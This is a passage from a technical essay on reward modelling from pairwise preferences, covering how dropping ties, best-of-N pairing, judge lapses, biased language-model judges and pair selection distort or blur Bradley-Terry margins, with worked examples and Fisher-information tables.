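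But a low tie rate on obvious pairs would not prove that dropping ties stretches the margins. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) asked a language model to name the features on which two texts differ, and treated its silence about a feature as information. Their statistical model assumes that this judge is more likely to mention a feature if the texts differ more on it. Once the judge mentions a feature, its choice of winner follows the logistic formula, apart from an adjustment for the order of the texts. If silence counted as a tie, the tie rate on the same obvious pairs would be only 5%, yet dropping the ties would leave the scale unchanged.

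The tendency to declare ties also varies from pair to pair. When Ameli and colleagues fitted both classical models to Chatbot Arena votes with a single tie parameter, the errors on ties exceeded 10%. Letting the parameter vary with the pair of chatbots reduced the errors by a factor of about 100. It also makes the two models harder to distinguish, because with a separate parameter for each pair, either model can reproduce any split between wins, losses and ties.

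Comparisons among three responses offer a stricter test. Suppose A is better than B by a true margin of 1, and B is better than C by 1. Under Davidson's model, the log-odds among decided votes are 1 for each of these pairs and 2 for A against C, so they add up. Under Rao and Kupper's model with t = 2, they are 1.31 for each of these pairs and 2.52 for A against C, which is 0.10 less than the sum. Detecting that shortfall at twice its standard error would take about 10,000 decided votes on each of the three pairs, so in practice a researcher would have to pool many triples.

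A developer who mainly wants to know whether dropping ties is safe could run a simpler experiment, giving a random half of the judges a tie option and making the rest pick a winner. If A gets 79% of the decided votes when ties are allowed but only 73% of all votes when they are not, dropping ties stretches the margins relative to forced choices, whichever model is right.

### What happened when developers trained on ties

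Only some of the experiments that trained on ties measured the margins. Liu, Ge and Zhu did so in a simulation, where they generated a known reward function, drew labels from Rao and Kupper's model and assigned each tied pair a random winner. They trained one network on these labels with the Bradley-Terry loss and another on the original labels, ties included, with the Rao-Kupper loss. The Bradley-Terry network's margins were further from the true margins, by an average of only 0.021 when t was 2 and 0.035 when t was 10. The formula predicts errors of 0.10 and 0.64 for a true margin of 1, so probably either the simulated margins were small or both networks had larger errors from other sources.

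Their remaining experiments used real text and measured only accuracy and win rates. Correcting the margins for the supposed bias raised the accuracy of a small DPO model from 53% to 60% on a standard preference dataset. They also asked two language models to mark the ties among that dataset's more than 160,000 pairs. Llama 3 found 847 and Qwen2 found 3,553, which suggests the threshold for a tie depends heavily on the judge.

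Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, found a much larger effect on margins in held-out data. They had a language model translate each sentence 32 times and scored the translations with BLEURT, an automatic measure of quality. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a "tied" pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese-to-English translation. With the weakest of three penalties for drifting from the original model, the average margins were as follows, with standard deviations in brackets:

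| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 (12.0) | 0.7 (13.2) |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 (3.3) | 0.4 (4.8) |
| Rao-Kupper version, both | 2.9 (4.3) | 0.0 (1.3) |
| Davidson version, both | 4.6 (5.8) | 0.0 (2.0) |

Leaving out the tied pairs more than tripled the average margin on clear pairs. On tied pairs, the margins of the model trained only on clear pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2, which means the model was nearly certain about many of them, sometimes in one direction and sometimes in the other. It still translated better than the ordinary DPO model trained on both kinds of pairs. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson versions matched its translation quality while staying closer to the original model.

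Neither classical model of ties can explain a change of this size. Chen and colleagues set t to 3, and at that value dropping ties adds at most 1.1 to a margin. A more likely cause is that BLEURT scores each pair the same way every time, so the clear pairs contain no contrary labels to limit the margins. In the tied pairs, the text gives little indication of which translation scored higher, so the labels act like noise. Because no population of judges voted on these translations, the experiment cannot show whether 8.2 or 2.4 is closer to the correct margin.

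Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, count a tie as half a win. This is correct under their stated assumption that the average label on a pair equals the share of the population that prefers A. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would agree. Judges with a perceptual threshold violate the assumption, but only slightly in the example above, where the average label is 0.71 and the share is 0.73.

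They tested the idea with simulated judges. A large reward model supplied a preference probability for each pair, and they drew labels with two, three or five levels from that probability. For a reward model built on a 1-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 76.7% with two levels to 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. The cross-entropy loss against the known probabilities, which is sensitive to the scale, barely changed, from 0.574 to 0.571. The assumption implies this, since all three kinds of label have the same average.

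A second experiment fixed the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. Here the loss changed dramatically and the accuracy did not:

| Share of ties | Llama: loss | Llama: RewardBench accuracy | Gemma: loss | Gemma: RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.04 | 76.6% | 6.48 | 83.2% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 76.7% | 0.60 | 84.9% |
| 50% | 0.42 | 75.5% | 0.58 | 82.8% |
| 75% | 0.53 | 77.5% | 0.61 | 82.4% |

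A model that predicted 50% for every pair would have a loss of 0.69. Without ties, both reward models did worse than that while still ranking more than 92% of held-out pairs from the same dataset correctly, so their margins must have been far too large. (The losses in the two experiments are not comparable: 0.33 is well below what a model trained on the exact probabilities achieved in the first.)

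This probably happens because of how the simulated judges declare ties. With three levels, a pair on which 73% of people prefer A gets the label "A" 46% of the time and "tie" 54% of the time, but never "B". Counting each tie as half a win for each response gives A the correct 73%. Dropping the ties leaves only labels that favour the better response, so no finite margin fits them best. Human judges are unlikely to be so consistent, but the example shows that dropping ties can in principle distort the margins without limit, whereas it causes no distortion under Davidson's model and modest distortion under Rao and Kupper's.

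### Graded labels and chosen thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on the human grades in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, using an ordinal method that learns the thresholds between grades together with the scores. On RewardBench, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on HelpSteer2 ranked 433 pairs wrongly, by an average margin of 3.83 and by as much as 20. The ordinal model ranked 282 wrongly, by an average margin of 0.50 and never by more than 2.5.

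Part of this improvement may come from a smaller scale. The team proves that if a model places every training pair in the right grade, multiplying all its scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. They therefore penalize large thresholds, and the strength of that penalty helps determine the size of the margins. Dividing the ordinary model's scores by eight would also have reduced its average error to about 0.5. Margins on correctly ranked pairs would show how much of the difference comes from scale, but the comparison covers only the errors.

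Another of their tests is more convincing because it removes the effect of scale. They took models already trained with three other methods for graded labels and fitted the best thresholds to each model's margins. Multiplying all of a model's margins by the same factor would multiply its fitted thresholds by that factor too, leaving its predicted grades unchanged. The ordinal model still predicted the exact grade of 29.7% of held-out pairs, against 16.1% for the best of the others, so the relative sizes of its margins were also better.

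One of those other methods is the loss Meta tried for Llama 2, which subtracts a fixed number from the margin before computing the Bradley-Terry loss. The number ranges from 3 for "significantly better" down to 0 for the weakest grade. This changes the scale directly. If 73% of judges prefer A and every judge calls their choice "slightly better", which subtracts 1, the best-fitting margin is 1.65, compared with 1 under the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

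Developers who use a model of ties often choose the threshold themselves, with similar consequences. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for generated video, criticises the Bradley-Terry model for often giving tied pairs sizeable margins. It uses Rao and Kupper's model with t fixed at 5, at which equally good videos tie two-thirds of the time. The threshold is in the same units as the margins, so a wrong threshold produces wrong margins. If the judges' behaviour corresponds to t = 2 and the developer sets t = 5, the model fits a true margin of 1 as 1.67, even when the training data include every tie. Developers can avoid this error by estimating t from the data.

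### Pairs built to be far apart

The *Skywork-Reward* method pairs the best of five responses with the worst. This is a form of best-of-N sampling, in which a developer generates N responses to a prompt and pairs the best with a worse one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) derives what a Bradley-Terry model learns from such pairs, assuming that the judge always identifies the best response.

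The simplest case to analyse is one in which the rejected response is a fresh random draw, independent of the N candidates. As the previous section explained, a response's score is then the logarithm of a ratio, here between its chances of appearing as the chosen and as the rejected response. Let F be the share of all generated responses that are no better than a given response. To be the best of N, that response has to beat N − 1 others, each of which it beats with probability F. If quality varies continuously, the ratio is therefore proportional to F^(N−1), and the margin between two responses is

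(N − 1) log(F / F′),

where F′ is the corresponding share for the other response. For a response at the 90th percentile against one at the 50th, the margin is 1.76 with N = 4 and 8.8 with N = 16. A reader who took these margins for judges' preferences would conclude that 85% of judges prefer the better response in one dataset and 99.99% in the other. The responses and the judge are identical in both.

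These margins depend on how the developer assembled the pairs. Raising N from 4 to 16 multiplies every margin by five without changing the ranking. With N = 4, the margin between the responses at the 90th and 50th percentiles is 1.76. If the developer doubles the number of generated responses by adding ones worse than both, these two rise to the 95th and 75th percentiles, and their margin falls to 0.71. Equal differences in percentile can also produce very different margins. With N = 4, the margin between the 50th and 10th percentiles is 4.8, nearly three times the margin between the 90th and 50th.

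Developers usually take the rejected response from the same N candidates as the chosen one, either at random or by picking the worst, so the chosen response is always better. When they draw it independently instead, the rejected response is sometimes the better of the two, and these reversals keep the margins finite. Without reversals, the loss keeps falling as the margins grow, so no finite margin minimizes it. The final scale then depends on when training stops, on any penalty for large scores, and on pairs that the model fails to rank correctly.

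Pukdee and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores cannot exceed a fixed bound, the margins learned from these pairs approach those for independent draws as N grows. The ranking is therefore trustworthy for large N, but the result does not relate the scale to how inconsistent any judge is.

An inconsistent judge would change the result. If the judge picks the best of N responses by Luce's rule, it chooses each response with probability proportional to its strength, so the odds of choosing one candidate over another equal the ratio of their strengths. Pairing the chosen response with a random other candidate then gives the true margins for any N. If the judge also picks the worst response by the same rule in reverse, and the best is paired with the worst, each pair reflects two noisy decisions that favour the same response, and the margins approach twice their true size as N grows.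 With a consistent judge, the scale is unbounded more because the choices lack noise than because the responses are far apart.

Pukdee and colleagues also identify a trade-off in the choice of N. A larger N widens the margins, which makes the ranking easier to learn because it takes a larger estimation error to reverse a pair. But as N grows, the data increasingly consist of the very best responses compared with the rest or, if the rejected response is the worst of N, with the very worst. Middling responses are rarely compared with each other. The paper measures this with connectivity, which is low if two reward functions can agree on nearly all the training pairs and still disagree on the test pairs. With independent draws, margins grow in proportion to N while connectivity shrinks roughly exponentially.

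Which effect dominates depends on the amount of data. In a synthetic experiment, larger values of N gave higher accuracy when there were few comparisons, but from 8,192 comparisons onwards N = 2 was at least as good, and at 131,072 it beat N = 8 by up to ten percentage points. With real prompts and a strong reward model as the judge, 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with N = 2. The larger N therefore needed only a quarter of the labels but twice as many generated responses, and N = 2 never overtook it. These experiments recorded accuracy but not margins, so they don't show how N affects the size of the scores.

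## What if judges treat obvious pairs differently?

A label-blind filter doesn't distort the scale if judges follow the logistic curve exactly for all pairs, including obvious ones. But real judges may be careless with obvious pairs, or may almost never get them wrong. In either case, no Bradley-Terry model matches their preferences on every pair, so the fitted scores depend on which pairs the developer keeps.

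### The closest Bradley-Terry model

Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training minimizes an average of prediction errors, weighted by how often each pair appears. When no set of scores matches the judges on every pair, the scores with the smallest weighted error (the projection onto the Bradley-Terry family) depend on those weights. A label-blind filter changes the weights, so it can change the scores even though the labels on the remaining pairs still reflect the judges' preferences.

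Suppose judges prefer A to B with log-odds of 2 and B to C with log-odds of 2, but prefer A to C with log-odds of only 2.8, because they occasionally slip even when the better response is obvious. The reward model gives each response a single score, so its margin between A and C must equal the sum of the other two margins. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit is 1.75 for A over B, 1.75 for B over C and 3.5 for A over C. If the developer drops the A–C pair as obvious, the model fits the other two exactly, at 2 each, and predicts 4 for A over C. The predicted preference for A over C rises from 97.1% to 98.2%, while judges actually prefer A 94.3% of the time. A more flexible reward model wouldn't help, since this one can already give each response any score.

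Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection on synthetic preferences built to violate the Bradley-Terry model, with a known best fit. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the typical error relative to that fit fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted preferences fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, whereas it reached 2.8 on data that obeyed the model. More data therefore brought the scores closer to the best fit but left most of the error in the predicted preferences. The experiment did not vary how common each pair was, so it does not measure how far a filter would move the best fit.

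*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes a similar dependence in language models that predict the outcomes of actions. A judge compares two candidate outcomes, and the probabilities that minimize the Bradley-Terry loss depend on the judge and on how the candidates are drawn, as well as on the outcomes' true probabilities. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) avoids the dependence by giving every pair of language models equal weight when it projects their log-odds onto the Bradley-Terry family. This is practical for a short list of models, but it requires an estimated preference for every pair, including pairs that judges rarely compared.

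### Judges who sometimes answer at random

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues assumed that human labellers follow the usual formula in 90% of cases and otherwise choose completely at random, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Let m be the attentive margin, the log-odds with which judges would prefer A if they always paid attention. They actually prefer A with probability

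0.9 × σ(m) + 0.05.

The probability that judges choose A never exceeds 95%, however much better A is, so the log-odds level off at 2.94. When the attentive margin is near zero, the random answers shrink the log-odds to 0.9 times that margin. A reward model that learns from near-tied pairs therefore has a slope of 0.9, and it predicts log-odds of 4.5 at an attentive margin of 5. The true margin there, the log-odds of the judges' actual choices, is 2.8. The model predicts that judges will choose the worse response once in 91 comparisons, but they choose it once in 18.

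Suppose half the training pairs have an attentive margin of 1 and the other half, the obvious pairs, have one of 5. Suppose also that the reward model can only multiply attentive margins by a common factor. Training on all the pairs gives a factor of 0.61, which is too low for the pairs with a margin of 1 and slightly too high for the obvious ones. If the developer drops the obvious pairs, the factor rises to 0.89, which increases every margin by 44% even though no labels have changed.

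Whether the stretched margins are worse depends on what the developer wants to measure. The predicted margin for an obvious pair rises from 3.1 to 4.4, which is further from the 2.8 that describes the judges' votes but closer to the 5 that describes their considered opinion. A developer who regards random answers as contamination might prefer 5 as the target, although the model would then look overconfident on new votes.

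### Judges whose errors follow a normal distribution

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes the noise in judgments is logistic. Many small independent influences on a judgment would produce noise closer to a normal distribution, whose thinner tails make large errors rarer.

If the noise in judges' comparisons is normally distributed and A is better than B by x standard deviations of that noise, judges prefer A with probability Φ(x), the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. The log-odds of preferring A have a slope of 1.6 at x = 0 and rise more steeply as x grows. At one standard deviation, the log-odds are 1.67 and a straight line with the initial slope gives 1.60, so the two are hard to tell apart. At three standard deviations, the log-odds are 6.6 but the line gives 4.8. A model fitted to pairs near x = 0 therefore predicts that judges at that distance will prefer B once in 121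 comparisons, but they do so once in 741.

The table compares the two kinds of judge on an obvious pair. For the first kind, an obvious pair has an attentive margin of 5 and a moderate pair has a margin of 1. For the second kind, an obvious pair differs by three standard deviations and a moderate pair by one. In the last column, moderate and obvious pairs are equally common.

| Judges | True margin | Predicted from near-tied pairs | Predicted from moderate pairs | Predicted from moderate and obvious pairs |
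|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% random answers | 2.8 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Normal noise | 6.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

Removing obvious pairs makes the predicted margin too large if judges are careless and too small if their noise is normally distributed. Keeping those pairs nearly corrects the overestimate but hardly changes the underestimate, because the Bradley-Terry loss penalizes overconfidence on an obvious pair far more than underconfidence. After training on moderate pairs alone, the avoidable loss on each obvious pair is about fourteen times higher with careless judges than with normally distributed noise.

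Real judges could have both faults. If the noise is normal and 2% of answers are random, a model fitted near the centre predicts a margin of 3.1 at two standard deviations, where the true margin is 3.4. It predicts 4.7 at three standard deviations, where the true margin is 4.5, and 6.3 at four, where the true margin is 4.6. The model therefore underestimates the margin for fairly obvious pairs and overestimates it for extremely obvious ones, and no single rescaling would fix both errors.

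Some methods avoid choosing a curve. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, allows an unknown and unrestricted relation between reward differences and preferences, and warns that assuming the wrong one can bias the inferred rewards. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) tested algorithms that assume a logistic curve on preferences generated from a linear one, and most performed significantly worse because of the mismatch. The paper's own method still performed well because it uses only the sign of each estimated difference in value, which discards the scale instead of correcting it.

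### How people judge easy choices

Psychologists who study perception have dealt with random answers for decades. In a typical experiment, an observer says which of two displays contained a faint pattern, and the researcher fits a curve to the share of correct answers at each contrast. However visible the pattern is, observers sometimes make errors called lapses, such as blinking or pressing the wrong key. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, add a lapse rate to the formula, which lowers the top of the curve below 100%. A standard reward model has no such term, so its predicted preferences can approach 100% as the margin grows.

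A single lapse can nearly halve the fitted slope. Wichmann and Hill give an example in which they fit a curve to six blocks of about 50 trials, with no errors at the easiest level. When they add one last trial at that level, which the observer gets wrong, the slope falls from 1.05 to 0.56. If they also let the lapse rate vary, the slope is 1.06 even with the error included, and the estimated lapse rate is 1.4%.

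They also ran simulations with true lapse rates of up to 5%. Ignoring lapses made the estimated slopes up to 30% too low. The bias was worst when the trials included very easy stimuli, which an observer without lapses would judge correctly more than about 95% of the time. More trials did not reduce the bias, so with larger samples the true slope often fell outside the 95% confidence interval. Estimating the lapse rate, constrained to between 0 and 6%, removed nearly all the bias once there were 480 trials. Fixing the rate in advance worked only if the guess was within about one percentage point of the true rate, and in Wichmann's own data the estimates for a single observer ranged from 0 to 5%.

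If 10% of answers are random, as assumed above, judges would get 5% of obvious pairs wrong, since half of the random answers are right by chance. That equals the top of the range for this observer. Preference annotators read long texts for hours and may well lapse more often than a practised observer in a laboratory, but we can't tell how often from the perception data.

Choice experiments in transport research are closer to preference labelling, because people weigh several attributes at once. Bliemer, Rose and Chorus (2017), in *Detecting dominance in stated choice data*, study pairs in which one option is dominant, meaning at least as good as the other on every attribute. They give two reasons to expect less noise in such pairs. People who weigh time and money differently still agree on a route that is both faster and cheaper, and they make fewer mistakes because the choice is easier.

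Their simulation shows how this could affect a fitted scale. They generated choices from a logistic model in which each minute of travel lowers a route's utility by 0.2 and each dollar by 1.2, except that everyone chose the dominant route when there was one. When about 70% of the tasks had a dominant route, the fitted effects were nearly twice their true size. When 25% of the tasks had one, the effects were about 22% too large, and dropping those tasks brought them within 2% of the true values. The simulation assumes perfect agreement on dominant routes, so the inflation was inevitable.

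The accompanying survey tested the idea on real people. Each of 360 respondents made 16 choices between two routes, taken from two of four sets of tasks. The four sets differed in how often one route was dominant, and Bliemer and colleagues fitted a separate logistic model to each:

| Tasks with a dominant route | Effect of one minute | Effect of one dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.385 | −2.66 |
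| 63% | −0.256 | −1.51 |
| 25% | −0.183 | −1.18 |
| 0% | −0.143 | −1.17 |

Both effects are more than twice as large in the first set as in the last. The model fitted to tasks without a dominant route would predict that 76% of people choose a $2 route over a $3 route that takes the same time, but 178 of the 180 people in the survey did.

Dominance is different from a large difference in quality. By the same model, a 20-minute route costing $1 is better than a 10-minute route costing $4 by 2.1 units of utility, nearly twice the 1.2 units that separate the $2 and $3 routes. Yet only 79% of people chose the $1 route, because they had to trade time against money. A similar pattern seems likely for text. Judges may agree almost unanimously on a response that is slightly better in every way, but split over one that is much more accurate but rude. A filter that drops pairs with high agreement would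 then leave mostly pairs that involve trade-offs, and a reward model trained on them would be underconfident about responses that are better in every way.

The survey also contains evidence of lapses. People chose the worse route 75 times, which is 2.8% of the answers to tasks with a dominant route. If these errors came from people answering at random, who would pick the better route half the time, then about 5.6% of all answers were random and the log-odds could not exceed about 3.6. The errors came from 51 people, 40 of whom made only one, mostly near the end of the survey. When the researchers removed all the answers from those 51 people, both fitted effects grew by 15%.

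Bliemer and colleagues recommend keeping tasks with a dominant route and letting the scale vary with dominance. In the combined data, their adjusted model estimated a scale roughly a third larger for these tasks, and more than seven times larger without the 51 people. Within the two sets of tasks that had the most dominant routes, however, it estimated a slightly smaller scale for tasks with a dominant route. For one of these sets, they attribute this to the mistaken choices, and acknowledge that learning and fatigue could also have affected the scale.

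### Differences that judges overlook

Judges can also split evenly over two responses that differ a great deal, if the difference is hard to notice. One answer may contain a subtle factual error, for example, that most readers miss. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, represents this with the formula

log-odds = η + β × (difference in considered value),

where β measures how much attention the judge gives to the difference that matters and η covers habits such as favouring the first response. If β is the same for every pair, it only rescales the scores. If it varies, a log-odds of zero can mean that the responses are equally good or that the judge noticed nothing. Xing proves that the choices alone cannot distinguish these explanations. A filter that drops near-tied pairs would remove both kinds, leaving a scale that reflects only the differences judges tend to notice.

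When judges' attention varies, the filter can also change the order of the scores. In Xing's example, A is better than B and B is better than C, and a small majority gets each pair right. Suppose the log-odds are 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C, and 0.5 for B over C, because that last difference is easy to see. If the three pairs are equally common, the fitted scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. The model ranks B first, although most judges prefer A to B. If the developer keeps fewer than a third of the B–C comparisons, A ranks first. Dropping them all also puts A first, but gives B and C equal scores.

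Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 decisive votes from Chatbot Arena on 74 pairs of language models. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds around any closed loop of comparisons (A against B, B against C, C against A) sum to zero. Departures from this rule accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. After a correction for chance, the best Bradley-Terry fit lost only about 0.0013 bits of information per vote.

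So the Bradley-Terry model is slightly wrong for these votes, but the test provides little evidence about obvious pairs. The largest log-odds in the data were about 1.8, where both curves considered earlier are still fairly close to a straight line. Xing notes that differences between voters and prompts could also have caused the inconsistency. Removing ties, which made up 31% of the original votes, could have caused it too. Under Rao and Kupper's model, dropping ties produces margins that are not quite additive.

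### Selecting pairs for a biased language-model judge

When a language model replaces the human judges, its preferences may differ from theirs in ways that cancel out over the whole dataset. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, show how selecting pairs can upset the balance. Let δ be the judge's probability of preferring the first response minus the human probability, and let X be the difference between the features of the two responses. The reward model learns the human weights on those features if the average of δX, called b, is zero. After selection,

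b(selected) = b(full) + E[(ω − 1) δX],

where ω is how many times more common a pair is in the selected data than in the full data, and E is the average over the full data. If selection favours pairs on which the judge errs in one direction, the second term is not zero.

Suppose that 73% of people prefer the better response in a set of pairs, half about coding and half about poetry. A language-model judge prefers it 83% of the time in coding and 63% in poetry. The judge's average over all the pairs is correct, and a reward model that treats the two subjects alike learns a margin of 1. If a developer then selects data that are 80% coding, without using the labels, the judge prefers the better response in 79% of the selected pairs. This raises b from 0 to 0.06 and the margin from 1 to 1.33.

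Calibrating the judge on the full dataset does not prevent this, because calibration only requires the judge's errors to average to zero among pairs it gives the same probability, and that average can change when the mix of pairs does. Du and colleagues also derive the resulting shift in the reward model's weights. The shift equals b multiplied by the inverse of a matrix that measures how strongly the predicted preferences respond to the weights. A small bias can therefore cause a large shift if the selected pairs provide little information about the affected feature.

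They instead estimate the human reward and the judge's bias together, and select the pairs that best separate the two. They tested this method on 49,635 Chatbot Arena comparisons with 17 language-model judges, adding 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels at a time. They scored each method by regret, the loss from acting on the learned reward instead of a reference reward fitted to a separate set of human votes. The figures below give regret in thousandths.

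| Method of selecting pairs | Regret | Accuracy on human votes |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| Most uncertain outcome (entropy) | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| Most informative, ignoring the judge's bias | 2.81 | 58.2% |
| Most informative, allowing for the bias | 1.99 | 58.3% |

The method that allowed for the bias had 29% less regret than an otherwise identical method that ignored it, and it did better in 14 of 15 random splits of the data. Selecting the most uncertain pairs, the nearest equivalent here to removing obvious ones, was worse than selecting pairs at random and also worse than adding no labels.

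That poor result may have arisen mainly because the uncertain pairs contained too little information to estimate the reward well, rather than because the judge was biased. Every selection method used the same final estimator, which already modelled the bias. Adding only human labels also raised regret, to 18.25, which suggests that the smallest samples produced very noisy estimates. The advantage of allowing for the bias when selecting pairs depends on knowing the bias's form. In a simulation where Du and colleagues had to learn that form from past data, the method that ignored the bias during selection did better until there was about as much past data as new labels.

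## How much do obvious pairs tell us about the scale?

A filter can leave the scale unbiased and still make it hard to estimate. If a developer keeps only near-tied pairs, without looking at the training labels, the fitted scale approaches 1 as the dataset grows, but in a dataset of ordinary size it may be 0.5 or 1.5. The loss of precision depends on how much information about the scale the removed pairs contained.

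### The information in one comparison

Statisticians measure this with Fisher information. Suppose a reward model has the right margins except for a common factor c, the scale, so that it predicts σ(cD) for a pair with true margin D. The true value of c is 1, and the developer wants to estimate it from votes. Let p = σ(D) be the share of judges who prefer the better response. As c moves away from 1, the log-probability of a vote changes with slope D(1 − p) if the vote went to the better response and −Dp if it went to the worse one. The Fisher information is the average squared slope:

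p × D²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × D²p² = D² p(1 − p).

In a large sample, the variance of the best estimate of c is one divided by the total information in all the comparisons.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at a tie and shrinks as votes become predictable. The factor D² grows with the margin, because a change in scale moves the prediction further when the margin is wide. At a tie the information is zero, since every scale predicts 50%. The product peaks at a margin of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time.

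If the scale is 1.5 instead of 1, the predicted preference at a true margin of 0.5 rises from 62% to 68%, a difference that takes many votes to detect. At a margin of 2.4, the predicted share of votes for the worse response falls from 8.3% to 2.7%. At a margin of 8, it falls from one in 3,000 to one in 160,000, and few datasets would contain any such votes at either scale.

The table adds the entropy of a vote, which measures how unpredictable it is and equals 1 bit for an even split.

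| True margin | Judges who prefer the better response | Entropy (bits) | Information about the scale | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.96 | 0.059 | 1,702 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.84 | 0.197 | 509 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.41 | 0.439 | 228 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.13 | 0.283 | 354 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.02 | 0.089 | 1,126 |

One comparison at a margin of 2.4 gives about as much information about the scale as 7.5 comparisons at a margin of 0.5. Even a pair on which 99.8% of judges agree gives more information than a pair on which 62% agree.

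Dropping obvious pairs therefore loses much more information about the scale than dropping near-ties. Suppose the true margins in a dataset follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Dropping the pairs within 0.5 of a tie removes 20% of the data and less than 2% of the information about the scale. Dropping the pairs with margins above 2 in either direction removes 32% of the data and 49% of the information.

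These figures depend on judges following the logistic curve, which is most doubtful for obvious pairs. If 10% of answers are random, a margin of 2.4 among attentive judges appears as 1.9 in the votes, and a margin of 4 appears as only 2.6. A developer who suspects careless judges would do better to rely on pairs with margins of 1 or 2 rather than 4, despite losing some precision.

### Why near-ties have a reputation for being informative

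Methods for choosing which pairs to label often favour those with predicted preferences near 50%. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that labels on near-ties are informative because these pairs are the most ambiguous. A vote on such a pair does have the highest entropy, but the information it gives is about which response is better. That suits their stated goal of a model that gets the sign of every margin right, whatever its size.

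A near-tie also gives the most precise estimate of its own margin in absolute terms. With 100 votes, the standard error is 0.21 at a true margin of 0.5 and 0.36 at a margin of 2.4. But the scale is a ratio, so the relative error matters more than the absolute error, and it falls from 41% of the margin in the first case to 15% in the second.

Zhao and Jun's analysis contains the same formula. In a simple case where votes on one pair give no information about any other, the number of votes needed to settle which response is better is proportional to 1 / (D² p(1 − p)). Near-ties need so many votes because each vote does so little to separate the margin from zero. A developer who cares about the order of close responses has to collect those votes, but they add very little information about the scale.

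Their example shows why concentrating on near-ties can still be efficient. Suppose there are 100 such pairs, 99 with a margin of 1 and one with a margin of 0.1. A method that reduces the uncertainty about every margin equally keeps collecting votes on the 99 easy pairs until it has settled the hard one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this takes about 10,000 votes, while a method that stops collecting votes on each pair once it is settled needs about 200.

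### Long distances and short steps

So far the reward model has been given the relative sizes of the margins. If it has to learn those too, it can estimate a wide margin either directly or by adding up smaller ones.

Suppose the best response in a set is 4 better than the worst, and a developer has n comparisons to estimate that distance. If all n compare the two directly, the variance of the estimate is 1 / (n p(1 − p)), or 57/n. The developer could instead find a response halfway between them and use half the comparisons on each step of 2. The estimate of each step then has a variance of 19/n. Variances add up along a chain of comparisons, and *Optimal designs for discrete choice models via graph Laplacians* (Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe, 2022) shows this for the more general case of a tree. The total is therefore 38/n, a third less than for the direct comparison.

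| Route | Variance | Standard error with 400 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 4 | 57/n | 0.38 |
| Two steps of 2 | 38/n | 0.31 |
| Four steps of 1 | 81/n | 0.45 |
| Eight steps of 0.5 | 272/n | 0.83 |

If we split a distance L into equal steps of size D and use n comparisons in total, the estimate of L has variance L² / (n D² p(1 − p)). The denominator is again the information about the scale, so the variance is lowest when D is about 2.4. With 400 comparisons, two steps give a 95% confidence interval of 3.4 to 4.6, which corresponds to preferences between 97% and 99%. Eight steps give an interval of 2.4 to 5.6, or 92% to 99.6%, and would need seven times as many comparisons to match the precision of two steps.

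When a filter removes obvious pairs, the developer has to estimate large differences in reward by adding up small ones. Suppose there are five responses, each better than the next by 1, and n comparisons spread evenly over the ten possible pairs. The variance of the estimated distance from top to bottom is 58/n. If the developer drops every pair with a margin above 1, only the four neighbouring pairs remain, with 40% of the comparisons, and the variance rises to 203/n. Replacing the lost comparisons with new ones on neighbouring pairs lowers the variance only to 81/n.

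All these variances are large-sample approximations, and they make the direct comparison look more precise than it is when there are few votes. With 50 direct comparisons at a margin of 4, there is a 40% chance that the worse response never wins, in which case no finite margin fits the data best.

The same arithmetic applies to reward models, although they combine evidence through features of the text rather than chains of responses. If one unit of a feature adds 1 to the margin, a pair that differs by x units provides x² p(1 − p) of information about the feature's weight. A dataset of pairs that barely differ on any feature therefore has the same weakness as a chain of short steps, because each pair provides little information about the weights.

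### Optimal designs and the scores they require

The theory of experimental design covers how to divide a fixed number of comparisons among the possible pairs. For any division, the information about all the scores can be written as a matrix. A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of that matrix, which minimizes the volume of the joint confidence region for the scores.

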